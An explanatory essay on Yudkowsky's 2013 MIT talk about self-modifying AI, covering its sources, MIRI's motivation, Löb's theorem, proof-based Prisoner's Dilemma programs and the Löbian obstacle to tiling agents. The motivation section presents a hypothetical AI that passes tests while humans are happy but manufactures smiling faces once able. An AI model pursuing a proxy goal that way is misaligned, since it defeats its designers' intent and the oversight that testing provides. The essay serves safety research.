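# Yudkowsky's 2013 MIT talk "Recursion in Rational Agents: Foundations for Self-Modifying AI"

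## The talk, its record and the logic it relies on

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the talk "Recursion in Rational Agents: Foundations for Self-Modifying AI" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 October 2013. He was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The talk was about programs that reason about programs, including themselves. In the first and longer part, Yudkowsky discussed programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove certain things about each other. In the second part, he discussed whether a self-improving program can have grounds to trust a successor (a program that it builds or turns itself into) that reasons as powerfully as it does. Both parts rely on a small body of twentieth-century mathematical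 logic, above all Löb's theorem of 1955, which limits what a mathematical theory can prove about its own reliability.

### The event and its sources

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, invited Yudkowsky and hosted the talk. MIRI's *Upcoming Talks at Harvard and MIT* lists it for 4:00 to 5:30 p.m. in room 32-123 of the Stata Center, a 318-seat auditorium. Aaronson wrote in his blog post *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago* that more than 200 people came. The post's comment thread contains the fullest surviving account of the talk. Yudkowsky spoke for 55 minutes, seemed to finish, and invited questions. He then told the audience that everything so far had been Part I, and spent his remaining 30 minutes on Part II.

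Yudkowsky spoke on 17 October. Aaronson, writing on 18 October, said that the talk had been the day before. MIRI's *2013 in Review*, by the institute's then executive director Luke Muehlhauser, mistakenly dates it to 15 October. The review also dates a Harvard talk by the researcher Paul Christiano to 13 October, two days earlier than the date in the announcement.

Nobody recorded the talk, as Muehlhauser's review confirms. Aaronson had promised a video within a week or two, but on 8 November he explained that the hired crew had written down November instead of October, missed the talk, and then stalled for a month before admitting it. MIRI released a recording that October with its *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), but it shows Christiano speaking at Harvard on a related and more technical subject.

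That leaves the abstract, Aaronson's comment of 18 October and the papers behind the talk. The abstract is evidence of what Yudkowsky planned to say, and the comment is evidence of what an expert listener took in. Aaronson was a fairly independent listener, because he wrote in the same thread that he was sceptical of many of Yudkowsky's ideas, though he called the talk "basically excellent". He acknowledged that he could not remember any broad lesson from the contests that Yudkowsky staged between programs. When a reader asked how the talk had defined a successor that does nothing "bad", he answered that Yudkowsky had gone through that part too quickly.

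The abstract and the comment differ on two points. The abstract offers, "time permitting", a third topic, a programme for replacing logical deduction with probabilistic inference, so that the things logic cannot prove or define become very small probabilities of error. Aaronson's account doesn't mention it. That omission alone doesn't prove that Yudkowsky skipped the topic, but Muehlhauser's review also lists only two problems for the talk, and when a reader asked about Christiano's lecture, Aaronson explained the probabilistic idea without suggesting that Yudkowsky had covered it too. Most likely, Yudkowsky ran out of time in the half-hour talk.

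The abstract and Aaronson's account also differ on how much Yudkowsky claimed. According to the abstract, the talk would show how to get round the difficulty of self-trust "without compromising logical expressiveness". Aaronson heard various "hacks" that did not satisfy Yudkowsky, and gathered that Yudkowsky considered the issue unresolved. The paper behind this part of the talk, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, supports Aaronson's impression. In its abstract, reproduced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they present technical methods that avoid the obstacle, but acknowledge that these only partly address "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

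### Why MIRI worked on such puzzles

Yudkowsky went almost straight into the technical material and, as Aaronson noted with some regret, never explained why he cared about it. Drawing on his own reading, Aaronson explained that Yudkowsky thought people must solve such problems before they can build a superhuman AI that pursues what humans would recognise as moral values, rather than one that, say, converts the Earth into paperclips. MIRI called an AI with such values "Friendly AI".

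MIRI became a research institute in 2013, the year of the talk. MIRI (2013) told its supporters in April that it had dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute, handed its rationality training and annual conference to other organisations, and decided to do less public outreach and more mathematics. Yudkowsky was still the only researcher on its staff. It held five workshops that year for 35 researchers, mostly graduate students, postdocs or independent researchers, and the results in the talk came out of these workshops. MIRI also wrote up its puzzles as numbered "open problems in Friendly AI", and the paper with Herreshoff was number two.

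MIRI observed that many of these problems make sense to someone who has never heard of Friendly AI, and that some, as stated, do not involve AI at all. That may be why Yudkowsky thought he could leave out the motivation. But MIRI also reported in the same review that researchers who took up the problems merely as interesting mathematics were less likely to produce anything useful to it, and that the year's publicity had led to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped.

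Ten days after the talk, on 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky had to give his reasons to critics. He and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the edited transcript of the meeting, and MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements after all the participants had approved it.

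Yudkowsky's argument began with the difference between learning and self-modification. A program that learns changes its data within a fixed set of algorithms, while one that rewrites itself changes the algorithms. He regarded each such change as a potentially critical failure, because an error in the part that controls later changes can "twist the future purpose of the system". Small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If, for illustration, each rewrite independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the program's goals, the probability that they would be intact after a thousand rewrites would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Yudkowsky therefore wanted self-modification to carry no separate chance of error at each step. Beliefs about the outside world would remain probabilistic, but the core would contain "something that always works, because it is like theorem-proving". The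 theorems would be about the program's reasoning rather than the outside world, because first-order logic, he said, suits transistors but is a bad fit for the external environment.

Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted a statistical guarantee, but only for the cases it covers. A thousand good draws from a barrel are evidence about the next draw from that barrel, but tests of a weak system are not draws from the situations that a vastly more capable system will face. His example was an AI that aims at smiling faces. It passes every test as long as it can get smiles only by making people happy, but once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it does that instead.

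Steinhardt and Amodei found such an AI implausible. They argued that a system whose grasp of the world was that brittle would break down well before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI in his example knows that smiles and happiness differ, and that the programmers have misunderstood its goal. His answer relied on a distinction between beliefs and values. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which the healthy parts of a system can detect, but if a tenth of a system's goals become corrupt, no observation contradicts them. This distinction meets the objection, since competence alone would not reveal that the goals were wrong. It does less to show that the remedy should be formal proof. Yudkowsky himself doubted that anyone could prove even that a program's reasoning would stay close to the probabilistic ideal, with no further loss at each rewrite.

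Karnofsky accepted that the problems might be extremely hard, and for that reason wanted to leave them until more advanced AI tools could help. Yudkowsky thought that AI development might by then be too fast to leave time for the work, and that tools that helpful might not be safe.

The talk's second topic was the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty that an agent acting only on proofs has in approving a successor that uses the same theory. Yudkowsky claimed much less about it than his critics had supposed. He said it was "not a big obstacle to AI" and thought it would probably turn out to be irrelevant. He valued it because it was "crisp", meaning that it specified something about reflective reasoning that nobody knew how to do, in a form that outside mathematicians could start working on. Steinhardt, who had understood him to mean that any solution would have to overcome it, was more interested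 in how an AI could acquire the right goals.

The wider motivation was also hard to convey. Yudkowsky recalled a conversation at MIT that soon turned to why anyone would want a self-modifying program's goals to stay stable. In a later exchange, which MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt proposed a simpler argument for the field, that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems and badly engineered ones can do harm.

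### Proofs about proofs

The technical material needs a theory strong enough to describe programs and proofs, usually Peano arithmetic (PA). PA's axioms describe the natural numbers. Every number n has a successor, n + 1, 0 is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Addition and multiplication follow their ordinary step-by-step rules. PA also includes induction, which means that if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number.

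All of PA's sentences are about numbers, but a number can encode any text, as in a computer file. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it. Arithmetic can express what such a program does, so for each sentence φ there is another arithmetical sentence, □φ, which states that some number encodes a proof of φ in PA. □φ is a claim about the existence of a proof, even when φ itself is a claim about prime numbers. PA can also express claims about what other programs do, such as that a given program halts and outputs "cooperate".

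Three facts about □ do most of the work (φ → ψ means "if φ, then ψ"):

- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. Given an actual proof, PA can confirm by calculation that it is one.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ join into a proof of ψ.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact, carried out inside PA.

The list does not include □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". These sentences, one for every φ, make up the soundness schema for PA. A theory that proved its own soundness schema would in effect prove that its own proofs can be trusted. Every sentence in the schema is true if PA proves only truths, which hardly any mathematician doubts, but it doesn't follow that PA can prove them.

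The other ingredient is self-reference. When two programs examine each other's code, each is examining code that examines its own, which seems to start an infinite regress. Aaronson reports that Yudkowsky dealt with this using the recursion theorem, a basic result of computability theory that a program can always obtain its own source code. The program can compute its text from a shorter template, since a text that contained a complete copy of itself would have to be longer than itself.

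A program can obtain its own text by using an operation, here called *fill*, that takes a template (a program text with a blank in it) and writes a quoted copy of the template into the blank. Consider the template "compute *fill* of ____, then do Q with the result", where Q is any task that works on program text, such as searching for proofs about a program's behaviour. Applying *fill* to this template produces a program that first computes *fill* of the template. The result is the program's own text, obtained without an infinite regress, and the program then does Q with it.

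The same device works for sentences, and logicians call this result the diagonal lemma. For any property of sentences that PA can express, there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ equivalent to the statement that ψ has that property.

### Löb's theorem

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a note in which the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire explains why so many MIRI papers cite Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. Briefly, he says the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. In Yudkowsky's talk, the theorem lets suitable programs prove that they will cooperate, but it also stops a program from endorsing its own standard of proof.

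Martin Löb's theorem is short: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. This seems odd at first, because the statement looks like something PA should be able to prove about any conjecture.

The argument starts by assuming that PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Informally, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

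1. PA proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. By the first fact, PA proves that this implication is itself provable: □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)).
3. Two applications of the second fact turn this into □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
4. By the third fact, PA proves □ψ → □□ψ. With step 3, that yields □ψ → □φ.
5. The assumption was that PA proves □φ → φ. Therefore PA proves □ψ → φ.
6. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ.
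7. By the first fact again, PA proves □ψ.
8. From steps 5 and 7, PA proves φ.

The assumption is used only at step 5, and the earlier steps hold for any φ. If "provable" were replaced with "true", ψ would be the sentence behind Curry's paradox, "if this sentence is true, then φ", from which ordinary reasoning seems to derive any conclusion. Provability is weaker than truth in that PA cannot in general prove that □φ implies φ, so the argument proves φ only under the assumption.

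Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, is a special case of Löb's theorem. If ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the consistency of PA is the sentence "not □⊥". *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* explains that "not A" is logically equivalent to "if A, then a falsehood", so "not □⊥" is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. This is the instance of the soundness schema where φ is ⊥. If PA proved it, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove ⊥, and so would be inconsistent.

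A stronger theory has the same limitation. Adding the soundness schema for PA to PA as new axioms gives a theory that proves, for every φ, that φ holds if PA proves it. But Löb's theorem also applies to this enlarged theory, with □ now standing for provability in it, so if the theory is consistent it cannot prove its own soundness schema. The diagonal device makes it possible to define a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema, but by Löb's theorem that theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

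## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

In the longer part of his talk, Yudkowsky applied Löb's theorem to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so under standard game theory, both should defect, which leaves them with 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

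The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate anyway. Because they are in the same position, they will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 2 points each if they cooperate or 1 point each if they defect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning "superrationality" and held that players need only know that they have similar minds. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call Hofstadter's claim controversial and start from a stronger assumption, that each player has some ability to predict the other. Yudkowsky was one of the paper's six authors. Its text dates from three months after the talk, but a draft was online before he spoke, so it is a good guide to what he presented.

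Programs can predict each other if they can read each other's source code. In this version of the game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code as input and then cooperates or defects. Several economists and computer scientists, including Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, found the same simple way to cooperate. The program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by submitting a different program. CliqueBot would defect against any other program, which would then earn at most 1 point.

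This kind of cooperation is fragile. If one programmer renames a variable, two CliqueBots that behave identically will defect against each other. A list of acceptable opponents helps a little, but a human has to do the reasoning in advance. The obvious way of simulating the opponent doesn't work, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays against itself. Each copy cooperates only if PA proves that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

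Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Suppose two programmers have written FairBot independently, with different code. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves each of them separately. PA can verify this, so it proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
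3. Together these give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

The proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it works even if they are written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the programs still cooperate when they search for proofs in different theories.

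The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. Aaronson mentions another program from the talk, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. Later authors call it CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. The proof uses the same four steps, with A and B now standing for the two programs' *defections*.

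### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 2 points when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and illustrate it with a person who has a cold. The person can stay at home or go out and infect others, and the virus can stay mild or mutate into something that puts its host in hospital. The payoffs can be arranged as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. As they acknowledge, the example depends on the virus not predicting its host's behaviour and on the host not caring about the virus's welfare.

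Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X if and only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with one extra axiom, which states that PA is consistent. The second condition needs this axiom because PA alone cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that even one sentence is unprovable in PA would prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects, because PA proves that DefectBot defects and, if consistent, cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates.

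CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets the 3 points. FairBot meets the second condition, and PA can verify that it does. The first condition is the same as FairBot's rule, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate for the same reason two FairBots do. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself, since PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

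Barasz and colleagues prove that some test against a third program is necessary. A program without one relies only on what PA can prove about how the opponent behaves towards it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with it. The program then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it has to treat them the same way.

### Calculating the outcome of a match

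FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*, which means their choices depend only on what can be proved about how the opponent acts against them or against simpler programs such as DefectBot. This makes it possible to work out the results of their matches without searching for proofs.

The first step is to translate the programs into provability logic, which consists of ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if", plus the symbol □. If a stands for "FairBot cooperates with X" and x for "X cooperates with FairBot", FairBot's code becomes a ↔ □x. A match is a small set of such equations. Equations that refer to each other may have several solutions or none, but *A primer on provability logic* explains that these have exactly one, because every mention of a choice is inside a □.

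The second step is to evaluate the equations on a chain of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call possible worlds. The sentence □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there.

When FairBot plays FairBot, the equations are a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. At level 0 both boxed sentences are true, so both programs cooperate. At level 1 both programs cooperate again, because a and b are true at level 0. The same happens at every higher level.

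When FairBot plays DefectBot, the equation is a ↔ □d, where a means "FairBot cooperates" and d means "DefectBot cooperates", which is false at every level. At level 0, □d is true because there are no lower levels, so FairBot cooperates. At level 1 and above, □d is false because d is false at level 0, so FairBot defects.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Outcome for the first program |
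|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | defects |

The settled value is what the programs actually do. Level 0 represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and so on for higher levels. Since all these theories are in fact consistent, the early levels don't describe reality. By using PA+1, PrudentBot in effect ignores FairBot's misleading cooperation at level 0.

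The calculation can stop once no boxed sentence changes from one level to the next, because none will change later. Each boxed sentence can change only once, from true to false, so a match with k boxed sentences settles by level k. This is why the calculation takes only polynomial time, as Aaronson reported, even though deciding arbitrary formulas of provability logic is, as far as anyone knows, much harder.

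Researchers have also looked for simpler ways to get cooperation than Löb's theorem. James Payor suggested a program that cooperates if PA proves "if my cooperation is provable, then you cooperate". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* recommends it because the argument for mutual cooperation needs two levels instead of four. But *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's, so Payor found an easier proof about the same program.

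### Modal Kombat

Yudkowsky went through at least ten such programs. He also demonstrated a Haskell program, written by his colleagues Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, that works out what any two of these programs will do. It can also run tournaments, which he called "Modal Kombat". Aaronson compared them to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments.

One example had a third move, "Nuke", which makes both players lose about 10,000 points. A program called ExtortBot defects if its opponent cooperates and plays Nuke if its opponent defects. Open source code makes this threat credible, just as it can make promises credible. An opponent that reads ExtortBot's code and wants points should cooperate, since getting 0 points is much better than losing 10,000. FairBot avoids being exploited by never cooperating with a program that defects, so it would refuse and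 lose about 10,000 points.

Aaronson understandably remembered no broad lesson, because Barasz and colleagues found no best program. The abstract's promise of an agent that "reliably outperforms classical game theory" cannot hold against every opponent. For any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against that program alone and cooperates with everyone else. Such opponents exist even among modal agents. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which do not. Barasz and colleagues didn't expect such programs to arise naturally and considered PrudentBot "good enough" for the modal agents one might meet in practice, but they had no formal version of this judgement.

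Another difficulty is that every modal agent looks only a limited number of levels ahead. WaitFairBot, a variant of FairBot, defects up to some chosen level and is willing to cooperate only after that, so on the early levels it is indistinguishable from DefectBot. If the level is high enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will already have settled on defection, and WaitFairBot defects in return. A similar problem is worse in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that, even if a player picks a modal agent at random, the other player can choose one that wins with probability as close to 1 as desired. The game therefore has no equilibrium among modal agents, although the ordinary version has a simple one, in which both players toss a coin.

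Later simulations give some support to a more modest lesson. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) took eight programs, including a FairBot with a limit on proof length, and simulated populations in which the more successful programs become more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. FairBot was the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium. The result depends on which programs take part, but when the researchers tried three other sets, all populations reached full cooperation in two of them and 97.5 per cent did in the third.

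### Limited proof searches

As defined, FairBot has to determine whether a proof exists among infinitely many candidates, which no real computer can check. A practical version would search only proofs of up to k symbols. Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that two of these limited FairBots still cooperate if k is large enough, by proving a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths. The result seems surprising, because FairBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that its own search through all such proofs succeeds. The proof they find is short enough because it uses what would follow if the search succeeded, which takes far fewer symbols than going through the search step by step.

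Even so, running such a search remains impractical because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k. Duclaux and colleagues determine what their programs do by proving theorems about them. They checked these theorems in the proof language Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents.

They also solved the open problem of what happens when a limited FairBot plays a CupodBot with the same limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns FairBot into CupodBot and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

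PrudentBot is harder to adapt because its second condition may require a proof that another program's search fails, and such proofs can be longer than the search limit. One example is a program that searches for a proof of up to k symbols that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, so the search fails and the program defects. A proof of up to k symbols that the search fails would lead to a proof of about the same length that the program defects, and the search would have found it. Barasz and colleagues said that all their theorems hold for limited programs "with the right parameters", and a much larger limit for the second search is the natural choice. If the limits are equal, some outcomes depend on the unsolved problem of how many symbols a theory needs to prove that it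 contains no contradiction of up to n symbols. The theory can always prove this by checking every case, but nobody knows whether a proof of about n symbols exists.

In practice, an AI may not need proofs if it can predict what an opponent will do by reading its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84 per cent of the time, even when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. Such predictions are useful evidence about an opponent, but FairBot's guarantee against exploitation depends on never being wrong when it concludes that an opponent will cooperate.

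In a second experiment, another model, Kimi K2, wrote programs that played each other and revised them nine times after seeing the opponent's previous code. Later programs examined their opponent's code much less than the first ones did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and mostly turned into variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could punish defection in the next round without having to predict it. The one-shot game that Yudkowsky discussed has no next round, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models would write anything like FairBot for it.

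## Why a proof-based agent cannot simply trust its equal

In the second part of the talk, Yudkowsky moved from programs that interact to programs that build other programs. He drew on the October 2013 draft of his paper with Herreshoff, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". An agent *tiles* if it approves of building successors that share its design and goals, and those successors approve of building similar ones in turn, like a pattern of identical tiles that can repeat forever.

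### The model

The agent has a goal, expressed as a sentence G, and looks for proofs in a theory T. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, the mathematician Benja Fallenstein (2013) restates the paper's rule that the agent takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T of b → G, meaning "if the agent takes action b, then G". Self-modification, which means writing a new program and handing control to it, is also an action, so the agent needs the same kind of proof for it as for moving a robot arm.

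Yudkowsky acknowledged that a realistic AI would work very differently from this model. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* compares the model to a theoretical machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a machine is a long way from Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, but anyone who can't describe it is too confused about chess to build Deep Blue.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) divides a similar agent into two parts. A "suggester", which can be as sophisticated as its designers like, proposes an action together with a proof that the action is good enough. A simple verifier checks the proof, and if the check fails, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. Nobody therefore has to trust the suggester, and someone who reads the agent's code can learn the rule it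 follows without being able to predict what it will do.

### Where the parent's argument fails

A parent that wants to build a successor is in the position of that reader. The successor may be cleverer and will make observations that the parent hasn't made, so the parent can't work out its actions in advance. The natural argument for building it is:

1. The successor will take some action, b.
2. It takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G, so T proves b → G.
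3. Whatever T proves is true, so b → G is true.
4. The successor takes b, so G holds.

The parent can get the first two steps from the successor's code. Step 3 infers truth from provability, which requires the soundness schema for T. If the parent also uses T, by Löb's theorem it can take this step only for actions it can already prove will lead to G. It would have to check every action the successor might take, which would leave little point in building a cleverer successor. A theory that proved step 3 for all actions at once would also prove that every action leads to G, so an agent using it would approve any action.

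This is the Löbian obstacle. It is awkward because the agent's designers rely on step 3 themselves. They consider the agent safe because it acts only on proofs and they believe that T proves only truths. The agent can't use the same argument to conclude that a successor of the same design is safe.

The obstacle also affects an older proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than staying the same. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a Gödel machine can't prove the consistency of a successor that uses its own theory. It also has trouble proving that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same, because it can't rule out that its present theory is inconsistent. If it is, the machine's verifier might accept a faulty proof that happens to recommend the best possible action.

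### Stronger parents, weaker successors

The obvious fix is to give the parent a stronger theory than its successor's. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA plus the soundness schema for PA, and let each later theory add the soundness schema for the one before. An agent using T₅ can then carry out step 3 for a successor that uses T₄.

That successor can build one that uses T₃, and so on down to T₀. Starting five levels up therefore allows five handovers and six agents. The sixth uses plain PA and can't approve another successor by this argument. The designers can start at a higher level, but each handover uses one up. Even an agent above all the finite levels would have this problem, because it could give its successor any finite level, but only finitely many handovers could follow.

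Aaronson came away from the talk with the same worry, that programs can apparently be confident only of programs weaker than themselves. A self-improving agent ought to become more capable, but here each generation can prove less than the one before. The problem affects even an agent that doesn't want to change, because in this model doing nothing amounts to replacing itself with an identical copy. An agent using T₅ can therefore approve a weaker successor but not carrying on as it is. Yet anyone who accepts T₄ as true has much the same reasons to accept T₅.

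### A descent without a bottom

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes an infinite "waterfall" of theories that avoids running out of levels. T₀ proves the soundness schema for T₁, T₁ proves it for T₂, and so on. The numbering now increases as the theories get weaker, so there is always a next theory.

One way to construct such a sequence uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA. Each Tₙ consists of PA and, for every sentence φ, the following axiom:

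*If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then φ holds if Tₙ₊₁ proves it.*

For any particular n, PA can decode the number and confirm that it isn't a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Tₙ then has the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ without the condition. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove the consistency of ZFC. This limitation keeps Löb's theorem from making the theories inconsistent.

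The proof that these theories are consistent starts by assuming that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest number n encodes a contradiction in ZFC. The extra axioms of Tₙ have no effect, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA, and the theories from Tₙ back to T₀ form an ordinary finite tower, which is consistent. This argument can be formalized in ZFC, so ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that by calculation, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ and all the weaker theories after it are consistent too.

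Consistency isn't enough, however. A theory can be free of contradictions and still prove falsehoods, and the theories in this sequence do.

### An unspecified number

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets every generation use the same theory. The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works in the same way for any type of data. Here the proofs have to work for any value of an unspecified number, κ. In a simple version, T consists of PA, the symbol κ and, for every statement φ about κ, this axiom:

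*If κ is greater than 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).*

T is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axiom is trivially true. Since T is true for 0, anything it proves about κ holds for 0, which makes the axiom true for 1, and the same reasoning extends to 2, 3 and so on. Applied to a contradiction, the axiom implies that T is consistent *if κ is greater than 0*. T can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so it doesn't prove its own consistency, as Gödel's theorem requires.

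An agent can use this theory by adopting the test "T proves that this action leads to no disaster in the next κ steps". Suppose a parent considers spending one step building a successor that applies the same test.

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps to worry about.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the parent checks directly that the building step is harmless.
3. The successor will act only on a proof that its action leads to no disaster in the κ steps after that.
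4. By the axiom, the parent can conclude that there will be no disaster in κ − 1 of those steps.
5. Together with the building step, that makes κ steps, which is what the parent had to prove.

The successor can repeat the argument with the same theory and test, so the sequence of agents can continue indefinitely. Each act of trust lowers the number by one, but no agent has to specify the number.

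The drawback is that the goal has to refer to κ. People who can see that T is true for every value of κ can conclude that no disaster will ever happen, but T itself can't generalise in this way, because it would then prove its own consistency. Some versions may also lose strength over the generations. One of Fallenstein's reports from December 2013 is titled *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*.

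An agent using either construction can approve an endless series of successors, so the abstract's promise was fair. But one construction gives the agent theories that prove falsehoods, and the other ties its goal to an artificial number, which would explain the dissatisfaction Aaronson noticed.

### The procrastination paradox

Two months after the talk, Yudkowsky described another problem in *The Procrastination Paradox*, one of seven short reports that MIRI released from its December workshop. According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so the participants wrote rough reports during the workshop and in the days after it.

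Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the paradox with an agent that wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, an identical agent faces the same choice at the next step. It waits if it can prove that the button will be pressed anyway. It reasons as follows:

1. If this agent waits, the next agent will either press the button or wait.
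2. If the next agent presses it, the goal is achieved.
3. If the next agent waits, it must have proved that a later agent will press the button.
4. Whatever the next agent proves is true, so a later agent will press it.
5. The button gets pressed in either case, so this agent can wait.

Every later agent reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. Step 4 is the same inference the parent needed to approve a safe successor.

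The waterfall in its original form fails because of the paradox. If each agent uses the next theory in the sequence, each proves that some later agent will press the button, and all of them are wrong. No contradiction ever appears, because a later agent might still press it. In the version built on ZFC, every theory similarly proves the false statement that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC, although each can also prove that its own number doesn't. More generally, if a program can list an infinite sequence of theories, and each proves the full soundness schema for the next, they can't all be true.

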